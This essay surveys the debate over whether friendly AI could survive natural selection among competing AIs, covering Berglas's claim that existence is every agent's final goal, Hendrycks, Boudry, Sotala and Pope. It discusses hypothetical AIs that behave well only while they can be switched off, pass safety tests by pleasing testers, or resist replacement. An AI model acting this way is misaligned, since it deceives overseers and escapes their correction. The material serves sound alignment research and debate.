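# Friendly AI and natural selection

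## The question and the terms it needs

A friendly AI is one whose goals reliably include the good of humanity. Some writers doubt that such an AI could last. They argue that when many AIs compete, those that spread best will remain, and an AI that puts effort into helping people will spread more slowly than a rival that doesn't. Others answer that people still choose which AIs to copy, that an AI can have goals unrelated to its own survival, or that a friendly AI strong enough to win the competition could also end it. The dispute draws on evolutionary biology and the philosophy of goals, and much of the confusion comes from words that the two fields use differently.

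### Friendly AI and superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) gave the term a near-book-length treatment. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By "Friendly AI" he meant the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition sets no upper limit on capability, so it covers both a system that runs a city's traffic and a descendant of that system that has improved itself far past the human level. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a safeguard, even if it works for a while, eventually fails completely. He also advised designers to assume that nobody will be able to restrain the AI by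 force.

He defined friendliness by outward behaviour and left the inner workings open, so an engineer might copy human friendship instincts into a machine or do something quite different. He did not list the friendly acts, because the right act depends on the job and the facts. For example, a friendly traffic controller sends cars down whichever side of the road leads to fewer accidents. He roughly summarised the aim as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

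When the subject is selection, behaviour alone is a weak test of friendliness, because a system might treat people well only while they can switch it off. In this dispute, a friendly AI is one that wants the good of humanity and continues to want it as its power grows. This definition can leave partly open what that good consists of. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagine the ancient Greeks giving machines their own values, including slavery, as a final goal, and conclude that the result would have been a tragedy. They mention a proposal to give machines a procedure for working out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser.

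A superintelligence, which some writers call a "hyper-intelligent" system, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, including scientific creativity and social skill. The definition does not specify what such an intellect would want. Muehlhauser and Bostrom call the human level "a small basecamp on a vast mountain side" and give two reasons why AI could move far beyond it suddenly. Cheap computing power may accumulate before anyone finds the right algorithms, so the first human-level program could run as a huge number of copies at once. An AI as good as people at designing AI could also improve itself repeatedly, using each improvement to make the next. People might then be no more able to bargain with it than chimpanzees are to bargain with people.

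### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. A woman might run for a bus to get to work, and go to work partly to pay for her daughter's piano lessons. If she wants her daughter to be happy for its own sake, then her daughter's happiness is a final goal and catching the bus is an instrumental one. If she got a car, she would no longer want to catch the bus, but she would still want her daughter to be happy.

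A program whose only final goal is to win at chess would have an instrumental reason to stay switched on, because it can't win if it isn't running, and another to get more computing power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the first reason as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes this slogan in his Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) to dispute the reasoning behind it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom accept that reasoning and argue more generally that self-preservation, resources and self-improvement are useful for almost any set of final goals. This claim is usually called instrumental convergence.

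A trait's selected function is the effect for which selection favoured it, and it is easy to mistake for a goal. A taste for sugar helped people's ancestors survive and have children, but a person eating cake wants the cake and may not want children. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* (Berglas 2014) uses the example of an apple tree, whose juicy fruit leads people to look after it and so keeps its genes in existence. From cases like this, Berglas concludes that existing is every agent's one final goal. A crux of the dispute is whether we can infer what an agent wants from the selected functions of its traits.

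### Natural selection

Natural selection is change in a population that comes about because variants with different heritable traits leave different numbers of successors. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions for it in a form that does not depend on DNA. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives them as follows:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in their traits.
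2. Retention: later versions tend to resemble the earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: different variants propagate at different rates.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote Lewontin's 1970 wording, which refers to bodies, behaviour, parents and offspring, and note that he dropped the reference to bodily traits in 1985. Retention is looser than biological inheritance. It requires only some resemblance between one version and the next, so copying, imitating or modifying a design is enough. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, illustrates the point with web browsers. Browsers differed, each version built on earlier ones, and users adopted them at different rates. Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on the technology underlying Google's Chrome.

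Hendrycks rests the three conditions on an equation by George Price that contains no biology. In one common form it reads:

change in the average trait = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × d)] / W

Here z is the amount of the trait an individual has, w is the number of successors it leaves, W is the average of w across the population, and d is the difference between an individual's trait and that of its successors. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors, and E is an average over the population. If all individuals are alike, or all leave equally many successors, the covariance is zero and selection has no effect. If successors draw their traits at random from the old population instead of resembling their predecessors, the term with d exactly cancels the covariance. Removing any one of Lewontin's conditions therefore stops the process.

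Suppose that one AI in a hundred is of a type that leaves 10 per cent more copies per round than the others, and that copying is exact. That type makes up half the population after about 48 rounds and more than 99 per cent after 100, even if nobody, including the AIs, wants this outcome.

AI could differ from biology in the source of d. In living things, d comes mostly from blind mutation and recombination, whereas an AI that designs its own successor chooses d. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (April 2026) models this case. In its model, humans control fitness by deciding which systems get computing power, while the programs determine what their successors are like.

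Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense, for an organism or AI that tends to spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, is selfish in this sense although it has no malice. It takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal, the fluke's next host, will eat it. An AI with generous goals could also count as selfish. If it cared only about its users, it might be so popular that people made millions of copies of it.

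Boudry and Friederich stress that Lewontin's three conditions are a minimum. Dog breeding meets them too. It is a form of artificial selection, in which people choose which variants to keep and copy, and they can choose for docility. Showing that AI development meets the conditions therefore doesn't show what kind of AI it would favour.

### Three separate questions

Writers on this subject often run together three questions that have separate answers.

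A friendly AI could exist if some system, however built, could be far more capable than people and still want their good. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, implies that this is possible in principle. Whether people could build such a system is a separate question, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom think that putting human values into a machine is hard but may be possible.

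A friendly AI could be possible but rare or short-lived, so whether it would persist among competitors is a separate question. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post of April 2026, grants that pure reason cannot force a goal on a mind, but argues that goals built around intelligence have an advantage among agents that compete and improve themselves. A friendly AI could fail to persist in more than one way. Rivals may displace it, as Hendrycks expects when some developers build altruistic systems and others build less altruistic ones. Or it may stay in operation while its goals change, which is value drift. The answer also depends on how long it would need to last. Berglas compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, though he allows that a skilful hand might keep it there for a considerable time. A friendly AI that lasted a century and used the time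 to make the world safer would have done a great deal of good, even if it failed afterwards.

Would an AI that nobody built to be friendly keep humans alive anyway? It might, if it found people useful or too much trouble to remove. Muehlhauser and Bostrom are pessimistic. They argue that an AI with almost any final goal, even solving a famous problem in mathematics, would want the resources people live on and would see that people stood in its way. The question does not depend on natural selection, since it applies equally to a single AI with no rivals.

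The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone could hold that friendly AI is possible but would lose out to less scrupulous systems, which would still keep people alive, or that a friendly AI would beat every rival but nobody will manage to build one. The step from "friendly AI would not last" to "humanity would not last" is the one most often left unargued, and it requires a view about what unfriendly AIs would do.

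The usual conclusion of the selection argument is that hyper-intelligent software would *not necessarily* support human survival. This means only that such support is not guaranteed, just as "an untested drug is not necessarily safe" leaves open whether the drug is harmless and gives no odds either way. Describing one coherent case of a hyper-intelligent system that does not support human survival is enough to establish the claim. Refuting it would require showing that great intelligence always brings concern for people. Muehlhauser and Bostrom reject the suggestion that smarter AIs would be more moral, calling it anthropomorphism and adding that it is easy to find clever people who are immoral.

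For a prediction of extinction to hold, the AIs that spread best would also have to be indifferent or hostile to people, powerful enough to displace them, without sufficient reason to keep them, and beyond anyone's power to stop. The modest claim could therefore be true even if the prediction of extinction is wrong, and proving the modest claim would not show that the danger is likely. Hendrycks takes a position between the two. He writes that a benevolent outcome "is not guaranteed" and that the worst scenarios are not certain, but he also thinks it likely that the most influential AIs will be selfish.

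The modest claim can still matter for policy. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that when the outcomes experts consider possible include the collapse of human society, governments should act on the worst of them. This rule is contestable, since almost any technology has some expert who fears the worst, but it does not require proof that disaster is coming.

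### A short chronology

In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted in "Darwin Among the Machines" that "the machines will hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". Yudkowsky's treatise of June 2001 set out friendly AI as a design problem and included a section called "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs will have a strong drive to preserve themselves unless their makers explicitly construct them otherwise. His argument is based on AIs' goals and does not depend on evolution. Berglas made natural selection central in 2014 by claiming that survival is the only final goal. Hendrycks gave the evolutionary case its most developed form in March 2023. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024 that selection under human control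 is more like domestication than life in the wild, but they agreed that AIs which reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger. In 2026 *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. Boudry answered in a letter, and the three replied on 2 July. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, all the parties now agree that uncontrolled Darwinian evolution of AIs would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is.

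## The argument that survival is the only final goal

In the strongest form of the selection argument, every agent ultimately wants only to exist. Anthony Berglas proposed this in the 2014 post *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, which includes long extracts from a book he self-published in 2015, *When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity*. He was arguing against the orthogonality thesis. If that thesis is right, an AI that starts out wanting to help people has no reason to turn its intelligence against that goal and will stay good to people indefinitely.

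Omohundro and others had treated survival as an instrumental goal. Berglas held instead that existing is the "super goal", his term for a final goal, and that making paperclips or playing chess is only a means to it. Freestone reached the same conclusion in *There is only one goal or drive*. He thinks that people who worry about AI are right about the danger but that their "working is backwards". He argues that an AI has to keep itself going before it can manage anyone's schedule, so self-perpetuation comes first and other goals appear only where they assist it.

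### The premises

Berglas didn't number his premises, but they come to six:

1. Things that are good at existing persist, and things that are bad at it disappear.
2. AIs will compete, because there will never be enough hardware to run every program that someone could write.
3. Work towards a goal that doesn't help an AI to exist uses up resources that a rival could spend on existing.
4. While people control AIs, doing what people want does help an AI to exist, because people switch off programs that disappoint them.
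5. Once people lose control, that benefit ends, and the goals that people gave the AI become a burden.
6. AIs that drop the burden will displace AIs that carry it, until the only AIs left are ones whose single final goal is to exist.

The claim that things good at existing persist is close to a tautology. Freestone says so outright, and Berglas used the word in a reply to a critic. The claim doesn't identify which traits help an AI to exist, so the argument relies on the claims about burdens and about people losing control to establish which ones do.

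His account of the period of human control is the least controversial part of the argument. He observed that software already competes for money and developers. Projects that attract funding gain momentum and attract more, while others fade away, and usefulness is only one of the reasons. He compared an AI to a farm animal, which lives and breeds if it has the properties its owner wants, such as speed in a horse or fatness in a pig. On this view, a helpful AI is helpful because that keeps it running, though it need not be aware of this.

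Berglas's conclusion goes further than these premises support. They concern what would be left after a long contest between AIs that nobody controls. But he also says that existence is the only final goal of every agent, including humans, whose other purposes he calls an illusion, and a paperclip-making AI that is still under human control. Much of the criticism concerns the difference between these two claims.

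### The paperclip makers

Berglas imagines several superintelligences that make paperclips. Through a random event or a programming error, one of them loses the paperclip goal and is left with "just the intrinsic goal of existing". It no longer uses resources to make useless paperclips, so over time it gets better at existing than the others and displaces them all.

How long AIs without the goal of making paperclips take to outgrow the paperclip makers depends on how much of their income the paperclip makers spend on paperclips. Suppose an AI could double its hardware every month by spending all its income on more hardware, and the paperclip makers spend a fifth of theirs on paperclips, so they grow by 80 per cent a month. If one AI in a thousand has dropped the goal, its descendants will run half of all the hardware after about 66 months. If the paperclip makers spend only 1 per cent of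 their income on paperclips, this will take about 115 years.

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run can reduce the burden of that goal much further by building hardware first and making the paperclips later. A commenter on the post put this in terms of patience. An AI that values one paperclip today the same as two in a hundred years can wait, and would tend to beat a power-hungry rival that values a 25 per cent chance of ultimate power today as much as a 50 per cent chance tomorrow. So the premise that other goals are a burden holds for an AI in a hurry to act on them, but is much weaker for one that can postpone them.

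Berglas also assumes that an AI that lost its paperclip goal would still want to exist. On Omohundro's account, the AI wanted to exist in order to make paperclips, so an error that deleted the paperclip goal would also delete its reason for existing and leave a machine that does nothing in particular. To produce the AI that Berglas describes, the error would have to replace the paperclip goal with a final goal of existing. That could happen, and selection could then act on the result, but the story can't be evidence that every AI already has the goal of existing, because Berglas assumes this in telling it.

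### The pencil and the place where it falls

Berglas compares an AI's goal to a pencil balanced on its point. The tiniest puff of wind can knock the pencil over, and nothing will stand it up again. Berglas thinks small changes will likewise move an AI off its original goal sooner or later, and none will move it back. One commenter answered that an AI's values would drift only until they reached a set of values that guarded against further drift. Berglas replied that they would drift until they reached the "core value of existence", and that selection would keep them there.

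A third participant objected that the AIs that are best at existing need not occupy "a precise corner" of the range of possible values. Only a narrow class of goals leads an AI to destroy itself, and a great many others are compatible with lasting a long time. If so, many different sets of goals could be stable, and an AI that keeps itself in good repair while also collecting stamps or looking after people may already have one of them.

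Writers who accept the selection argument also disagree about which goals selection would ultimately favor. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that goals built around intelligence have the advantage, and that any final outcome would be neither human morality nor paperclips. An AI that wants to understand everything might treat people quite differently from one that wants only to exist. The argument's premises don't determine which would win.

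### Competition inside one AI

Berglas argues that the competition natural selection requires occurs within a single AI as well as between AIs. An AI will consist of many components, and unlike a brain, it can swap them at any time. If someone writes a better theorem prover, the AI will replace its old one, which in effect dies. It doesn't matter whether a person or the AI itself makes the change. Genes compete in much the same way, but an animal's genes are fixed at conception, so their competition takes millennia, while software components could replace one another in minutes. Berglas concludes that over time an AI will consist of "the components that are best at promoting themselves".

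The theorem prover doesn't quite support this. The AI replaces the old prover because the new one is better at proving theorems, which is what the rest of the AI uses it for. A paperclip-making AI that keeps replacing its parts with more useful ones will get better at making paperclips. The parts can work against the whole only if some component can spread for reasons other than its usefulness. Berglas gives the example of plasmids, small packets of DNA that bacteria pass to each other. The bacterium that sends one spends energy without any direct benefit to itself, while the genes in the packet gain a new host.

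A later essay, *The convergent dynamic we missed*, supplies the missing condition. It argues that an AI's built-in error correction can't catch every effect its components have on the world, and that the uncaught effects will tend to favour the components' continued existence. The components need conditions that mostly don't overlap with what human bodies need, so the planet would gradually become uninhabitable for people. This argument is stronger than the theorem prover one, and it doesn't require the AI to want anything. It does require the uncaught effects to accumulate in one direction faster than a superintelligence, which presumably also cares about its own integrity, can notice and repair them.

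### Why software would have little ground for altruism

Berglas traces human kindness to particular facts about human life. People die, so they have children and love them. They need mates, so they form lasting bonds. One person's strength and knowledge are limited, so people live in tribes, and those who behave badly risk expulsion. He argues that altruism grows out of giving to children, family and tribe, and out of a general wish to be liked.

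He then argues that none of these facts applies to software. A program doesn't die of old age, because it can move to new hardware, so it doesn't need children and never develops parental love. The nearest thing it has to sex is swapping components with another AI. It has little use for a tribe, because an AI that gains more hardware can run its own mind on it instead of managing colleagues.

Instinct would also play a smaller role in an AI. Most people who see an old woman leave an office with her pension in her purse never consider killing her for the money, even if they could be certain of getting away with it. Berglas thinks people have this instinct because those who lacked it tended to break the rules and suffer for it. An AI that had helped to program itself would understand its own mind, and would work out case by case what was best for its survival. He expects such AIs to keep a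 reputation for honesty with other powerful AIs, because that would benefit them. But he finds it "difficult to see any driving motivation for altruism", and without one an AI would have no altruistic reason to support human beings.

This is a plausible account of how human altruism evolved, and it shows that AIs would be unlikely to acquire kindness the same way. But people design AIs, and a commenter pointed out that designers can give a program a goal directly, such as doing one task and then shutting down, without any evolutionary history. Designers could give an AI concern for people in the same way. Berglas would answer that selection will remove this concern once people lose control, but that answer depends on the premise about burdens. The lack of children and mates helps explain why AIs would not evolve kindness from nothing, but it adds little to the question of whether an AI would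 lose kindness that its designers had given it.

### Generations, numbers and the present tense

An early objection in the post's comments was that natural selection needs time. The commenter wrote that if we met an AI that had crossed the universe, we could assume that something like evolution had shaped it. But a newly built AI has been through no selection, and it "may do pretty much anything". Another commenter replied that selection depends on the number of rounds, and that an AI that sends out slightly varied copies of itself, or simulates variants and releases the promising ones, could evolve far faster than any animal. Berglas likewise expects AIs to improve themselves over hours.

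Speed answers the objection only for an AI that scatters varied copies of itself. An AI that tests variants of itself in simulation will choose between them by its own standard. A paperclip maker would release the variants it expects to make the most paperclips. Repeating this process quickly would preserve its goal, unless testing errors let through variants that spread well for some other reason.

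Berglas concedes that natural selection would no longer apply if there were only one AI and no competition, but he doubts that such a state could last. In a separate reply, he wrote that an AI would be neither discrete nor homogeneous, because it would have to run on many computers, with many processes working more or less independently. He thought it would almost certainly fragment. One commenter added that signals take time to cross the world, so copies of an AI in different cities might come to resemble its children.

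In Berglas's own thought experiment, AIs merge as well as compete. Three AIs called Alice, Bob and Carol share each new component that one of them develops, and become more alike until they are essentially one AI on five computer systems. Then Alice keeps a new component to herself to dominate the others, and the group splits. Selection needs variation, which the AIs lose by sharing components and regain when Alice keeps one secret. For selection to start among the parts of an AI that runs in many places, the parts must also come to differ in their goals, pass the differences on, and gain hardware because of them.

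The strongest objection came from a critic in the same thread, who accepted for the sake of argument that all AIs might end up valuing existence after selection had had plenty of time. The critic argued that this wouldn't make existence every agent's goal at all times, or mean that it influences any agent's decisions today. In the meantime, other forces would dominate, including people's choices of digital assistants that seem friendly. The critic thought Berglas had turned an evolutionary way of speaking into a metaphysical claim.

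Berglas conceded that the key question was whether an AI's goals can stay stable. He restated his position to say that if there are several AIs, and their goals are at all unstable, then the AIs whose goals are best for existence will be the ones that exist. He said it "is unclear" what those goals would be, and allowed that they might include friendliness to other AIs. This version is much easier to defend, but it no longer says that existence is the only final goal of any agent.

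### Stretching the word "survival"

When a reader remarked that people have many goals that serve neither survival nor reproduction, Berglas challenged him to find one. Berglas said that people dance to attract mates, and that they follow moral rules because people who follow them fit in and have grandchildren. Others gave celibacy, suicide and dying for strangers as counterexamples. Berglas answered that these are rare, that art is related to creativity, which helps survival, and that dying for one's family makes sense because genes are what count.

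A critic of Berglas's claim that survival is the only final goal points out that people understand survival in different ways. One person thinks it means living on through children. Another thinks it means eternal life, which he hopes to earn by celibacy and good works, and a third stocks a bunker with guns and food. If all three are pursuing survival, the word covers opposite ways of life, and knowing that an AI "wants to survive" wouldn't tell us whether it will protect people or remove them. If survival means only keeping oneself or one's genes going, the claim has content, but people who choose celibacy or suicide are counterexamples. Berglas needs this narrow meaning to predict how AIs will behave, but his claim fits human behavior only under the broad one.

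Selection can explain a desire even if the desire doesn't serve the person who has it. One commenter cited two studies reporting that the maternal female relatives of gay and bisexual men have more children than other women. A gene that raised women's fertility could spread even if it made some men less likely to become fathers. This reasoning is sound whether or not the findings hold up, and it separates the success of a gene from the wants of the man who carries it. Selection also leaves by-products. Another reader suggested that the ability to look at one's own thinking from outside helps people learn, and may also make them kinder by leading them to notice that they are not special. He wrote that it would be a strange coincidence if every mental trait that helps an animal survive served no other end.

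Berglas conceded that evolutionary thought has a weakness here because it "can explain just about anything". A theory that would fit a selfish AI and a selfless one equally well gives no reason to expect either.

### What selection favoured and what the agent wants

All this rests on the difference between the function a trait was selected for and its bearer's goal. Berglas conflates the two, as his own examples show.

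Berglas's example is a toaster. One that doesn't make toast gets thrown away, so the toasters in people's kitchens mostly work. The designer and the user want toast, but the toaster doesn't want to make it or to avoid being thrown away. Berglas is aware of this, and says that people don't need to know the purpose of their morals any more than a toaster needs to know its purpose. That seems right, but it implies that this kind of purpose isn't a goal the toaster has.

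Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had something like a goal. It searched through possible moves, scored the resulting positions and picked the best. Berglas says that its makers would have turned it off if it had played badly, which is probably true, but it made no attempt to prevent this. Its score took account of pawns and kings and ignored the chance that IBM would turn it off. If we say that Deep Blue wanted anything, it wanted good chess positions. *Instrumental Divergence*, a philosophy paper about an imagined AI called Sia, asks why such a system would need desires at all, since it might play chess or direct air traffic without wanting anything.

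An apple tree doesn't even score its options the way Deep Blue scores chess positions. Its fruit is sweet because of natural selection. When Berglas says that existence is the goal, he attributes that goal to the tree's genes, which are not agents and don't choose anything.

A commenter in the thread asked Berglas whether a rock's goal is to exist. He said no, because a rock is passive, whereas a worm's goal "is most certainly to exist", or more precisely its genes' goal is. Asked about volcanoes, he explained that a thing is passive if it can't produce offspring that resemble it. But this makes having a goal the same as being subject to natural selection. The claim that everything with a goal has the goal of existing then follows from the definition, and it doesn't describe what goes on inside a worm. By the same test, Deep Blue would have no goal either, because it had no offspring.

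Human beings can describe what they want, so it is easy to see when their wants differ from the effects that natural selection favoured. A couple using contraception want sex and closeness but not a baby just now. Adoptive parents spend years of effort and a great deal of money on a child who carries none of their distinctive genes. Parental care spread because it usually helped the carer's own genes, but adoptive parents want their child to be well.

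One commenter imagined an ending to the paperclip story in which the AI has used up all the matter within reach except its own hardware. An AI that valued existence for its own sake would stop there, but one that had stayed alive only to make paperclips would turn itself into the last few. Until then, the two would behave almost identically, so an observer could not tell from an AI's self-protection which kind it was.

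### Organisms carry out adaptations

Yudkowsky has long urged people who write about AI to make this distinction, using a term from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, the founders of evolutionary psychology. In a statement that opens the LessWrong wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they described organisms as "adaptation-executers", which act out the adaptations they inherited rather than calculate how to leave the most descendants. Natural selection can't adjust an individual's behaviour to suit its particular situation.

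People inherited their ancestors' liking for sugar but not the reason that liking had spread. Their taste buds still respond as they did when calories were scarce, because evolution is too slow to have caught up with the change. If taste buds adjusted to maximise fitness, a person who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Evolution, in the LessWrong wiki's phrase, is just a "historical-statistical macrofact" about which ancestors reproduced.

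As animals grew cleverer, they worked out more of their behaviour for themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes early creatures with fixed responses, such as growing towards light, and later ones with drives such as hunger, which leave the animal to find its own way of satisfying them. Evolution gave people hunger, but they work out for themselves that they can open the fridge for a slice of Swiss cheese. A clever animal can be very inventive in satisfying a drive without caring why it has that drive.

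Deep Blue only executed instructions, but we can also describe it as trying to win. We can't describe an animal that executes adaptations as trying to leave descendants in the same way, because the two behave differently in new situations. Given a position it had never met, Deep Blue worked out which move would help it win. A person given a reliable contraceptive doesn't work out how to have the most descendants. A man who wanted that above all would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly any men do, including biologists who understand the theory.

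### What human evolution shows about AI

The same facts are also used in an argument about training. Biologists measure a gene's success by inclusive genetic fitness, which counts both its carriers' offspring and the help carriers give to relatives with the same gene. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky argues that human behaviour stayed roughly in line with this measure until long after the invention of farming, then diverged in one fast burst when contraception and much other technology arrived and the assumptions that had kept it in line failed together. He fears that AI training will likewise seem to have given a system the right goals, and that the mismatch will appear only once the system is very capable. People who write about AI often call such a break a "sharp left turn".

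Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* quotes the passage to dispute it. He objects to the premise about fitness, arguing that nothing ever selected humans for fitness as such. He imagines a breeder selecting for lightness among a hundred moths, of which 36 carry two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 carry one and 16 carry none. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third, and each breeding moth contributes a hundred gene copies to the next generation. The light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark one goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was aiming at lightness, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly he favoured it. In nature the favoured trait keeps changing. English moths grew darker when factories blackened the cities,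 and lighter again when the air cleared.

Sotala also denies that people have abandoned the desires that selection gave them. Those desires always included having sex, having children and looking after them, and they always competed with other wants. People limited their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ache, a foraging people of Paraguay, parents disposed of about a fifth of their children, and fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded infanticide after 54 of 141 births. In a 2022 study, 78 per cent of those polled had children or wanted them. Sotala finds this mildly hopeful, because training an AI to care about human values looks more like selecting humans to care about their offspring, a trait that has lasted, than like selecting them for an abstract quantity.

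A commenter accepted much of this but disputed the moral. He wrote that moth colour isn't random. Dark moths spread because they survived better, so survival and reproduction come closer to being the target than any colour does. His deeper point was that the worry never depended on new desires appearing, because the old ones can persist while their effects change. For example, an AI might have wanted tiny metal squiggles from the start and made people happy only because unhappy people would switch it off. Once nobody could switch it off, the same desire would lead it to make squiggles, and people would die.

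In response, Sotala separates two claims. He accepts the weak one, that the process which created a behaviour does not control it afterwards, so nobody should assume that a trained AI will keep to its trainers' purpose when circumstances change. This claim is enough to answer Berglas. Sotala rejects the strong claim, that human history gives positive reason to expect a drastic departure from that purpose. His evidence on family size counts against it, though the falling birth rates he mentions count somewhat in its favour.

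Others doubt that humans have departed from selection's standard in any way that matters. On this view, selection in the broadest sense favours whatever continues to exist, whether a gene, an idea or a rock at the bottom of a mountain. People are doing very well by this measure, since their descendants might one day live among the stars. Jacob Cannell reaches a similar conclusion in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, arguing that human intelligence has been a great success by evolution's "own utility function" because it enormously increased the success of human genes. He also argues that if clever species commonly became too clever to reproduce, the historical record should contain signs of them, such as the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants.

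The absence of ruins is weak evidence, since a species could die out well before it built anything that would last for millions of years. The same history also fits many descriptions of what evolution was "trying" to increase, such as strands of DNA, copies of any kind, or mere persistence. Humans do well by some of these measures but would do badly by others if they replaced their DNA or moved into computers. The broadest measure, persistence, is awkward for Berglas because if humans are among the best things in the world at existing, they became so with many loves and appetites, and without existence as their only goal.

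Quintin Pope objects to using human evolution as a model of AI training at all. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) describes what happens in each generation. Animals are born and together perform billions of learning steps. Then they die, almost everything they learned is lost, and the balance of inherited traits shifts slightly. Evolution takes one step for every few billion taken by the brains it produces, so once those brains could pass on knowledge through culture, they were bound to outpace evolution. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns enters the shared stock of knowledge, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

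Developers don't train AIs by starting a new learner from scratch, letting it learn for billions of steps and then deleting it after one small correction. Pope argues that to make an AI diverge from its training by the same mechanism that made humans diverge from what natural selection optimised for, developers would have to build a learner whose objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimising power than the process that oversees it, and let it run without supervision.

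Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that a standard which forbids citing any event we can explain would rule out nearly every argument from past cases. Pope, commenting under the *Response*, said his complaint was about causes. He had imagined a car company run by alien clowns that uses landmines as hubcaps. However many cars it sells, its accidents are no evidence about other car makers, because different causes are involved. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, the character who defends the comparison replies that evolution is still our only example of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence inside it. He grants that training differs from natural selection but thinks the differences don't affect the lesson.

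Pope's contrast is a good reason not to predict dates or speeds from human history. It is less convincing as evidence that a trained system will want what its trainers intended, since correcting a learner at every step still corrects only its behaviour. The contrast may also have weakened since 2023, because developers now train systems to reason at length before they answer, so more of the search happens inside the trained system. Pope's objection concerns how training shapes a single AI, so it doesn't apply to Berglas's argument about AIs that compete after their training has finished.

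### Selecting for friendliness leaves the same gap

If critics of Berglas argue that selection for spreading doesn't make AIs want to spread, because a selected function is not the same as a goal, they must also accept that selection for helpfulness doesn't make AIs want to help.

An AI that cares only about finishing its current task might still spread because companies find it useful and make many copies. Selection might even work against a wish to survive. Berglas noticed that when an AI rewrites its own mind, the previous version stops running, so self-improvement is a kind of suicide. He compared it to the salmon and the giant octopus, which die soon after they breed. An AI that dreaded replacement would refuse the upgrade and lose to AIs that didn't mind being replaced.

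This is only mildly reassuring, because an AI can crowd people out without having survival as a goal. Freestone imagines one that gains immense power, wipes out humanity in the course of some absurd project, and then shuts down because nobody is left to run the power stations. Predators can similarly starve after eating all their prey.

Suppose a developer tests many AIs and keeps the ones that treat people well. Some may pass because they care about people. Others may pass because they want approval, have learned which answers the testers like, or behave well to avoid being switched off. All of them get the same score, as the two paperclip makers did before they ran out of matter. Their behaviour will differ only in conditions that the tests didn't cover, such as when an AI has become too powerful to switch off.

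Berglas thinks that an AI that understood itself would do whatever was best for its survival. But learning why selection had favoured its traits would give an AI no reason to adopt survival as a goal unless it already wanted to survive, just as studying biology doesn't make students want as many children as possible. Similarly, if an AI was kind for reasons unrelated to its makers' hopes, learning that they had selected it for kindness wouldn't change what it wanted.

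Adoption suggests that selection can produce a goal much better than its own criterion. Natural selection favored only the spread of genes, yet it produced parents who love adopted children. Developers also have some advantages over evolution. They can hold their criterion constant, as Sotala notes, and they can watch a system while it learns. They can also try to look inside it to check whether it has the goals they intended, although it is an open question how well anyone can do that with a system much cleverer than its makers.

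## Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

Berglas expected natural selection to leave AIs with a single final goal. Other writers expect intelligence alone to have a similar effect, either because a clever enough mind would work out what is right or because it would come to value intelligence above all else. Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not fix an agent's goals in this way. Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that almost any pairing of the two is possible in principle.

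Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A highly intelligent AI might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate digits of pi forever. The sand-counting AI could run a company to pay for its surveys and outwit anyone who tried to stop it, without ever wondering whether counting sand was worthwhile. Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long.

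### Four claims under one name

People use the name "orthogonality" for at least four claims:

- Possibility: for almost any final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist.
- Difficulty: building such an agent is no harder than working out how to achieve its goal.
- Likelihood: AIs with strange or unfriendly goals are likely to arise in practice.
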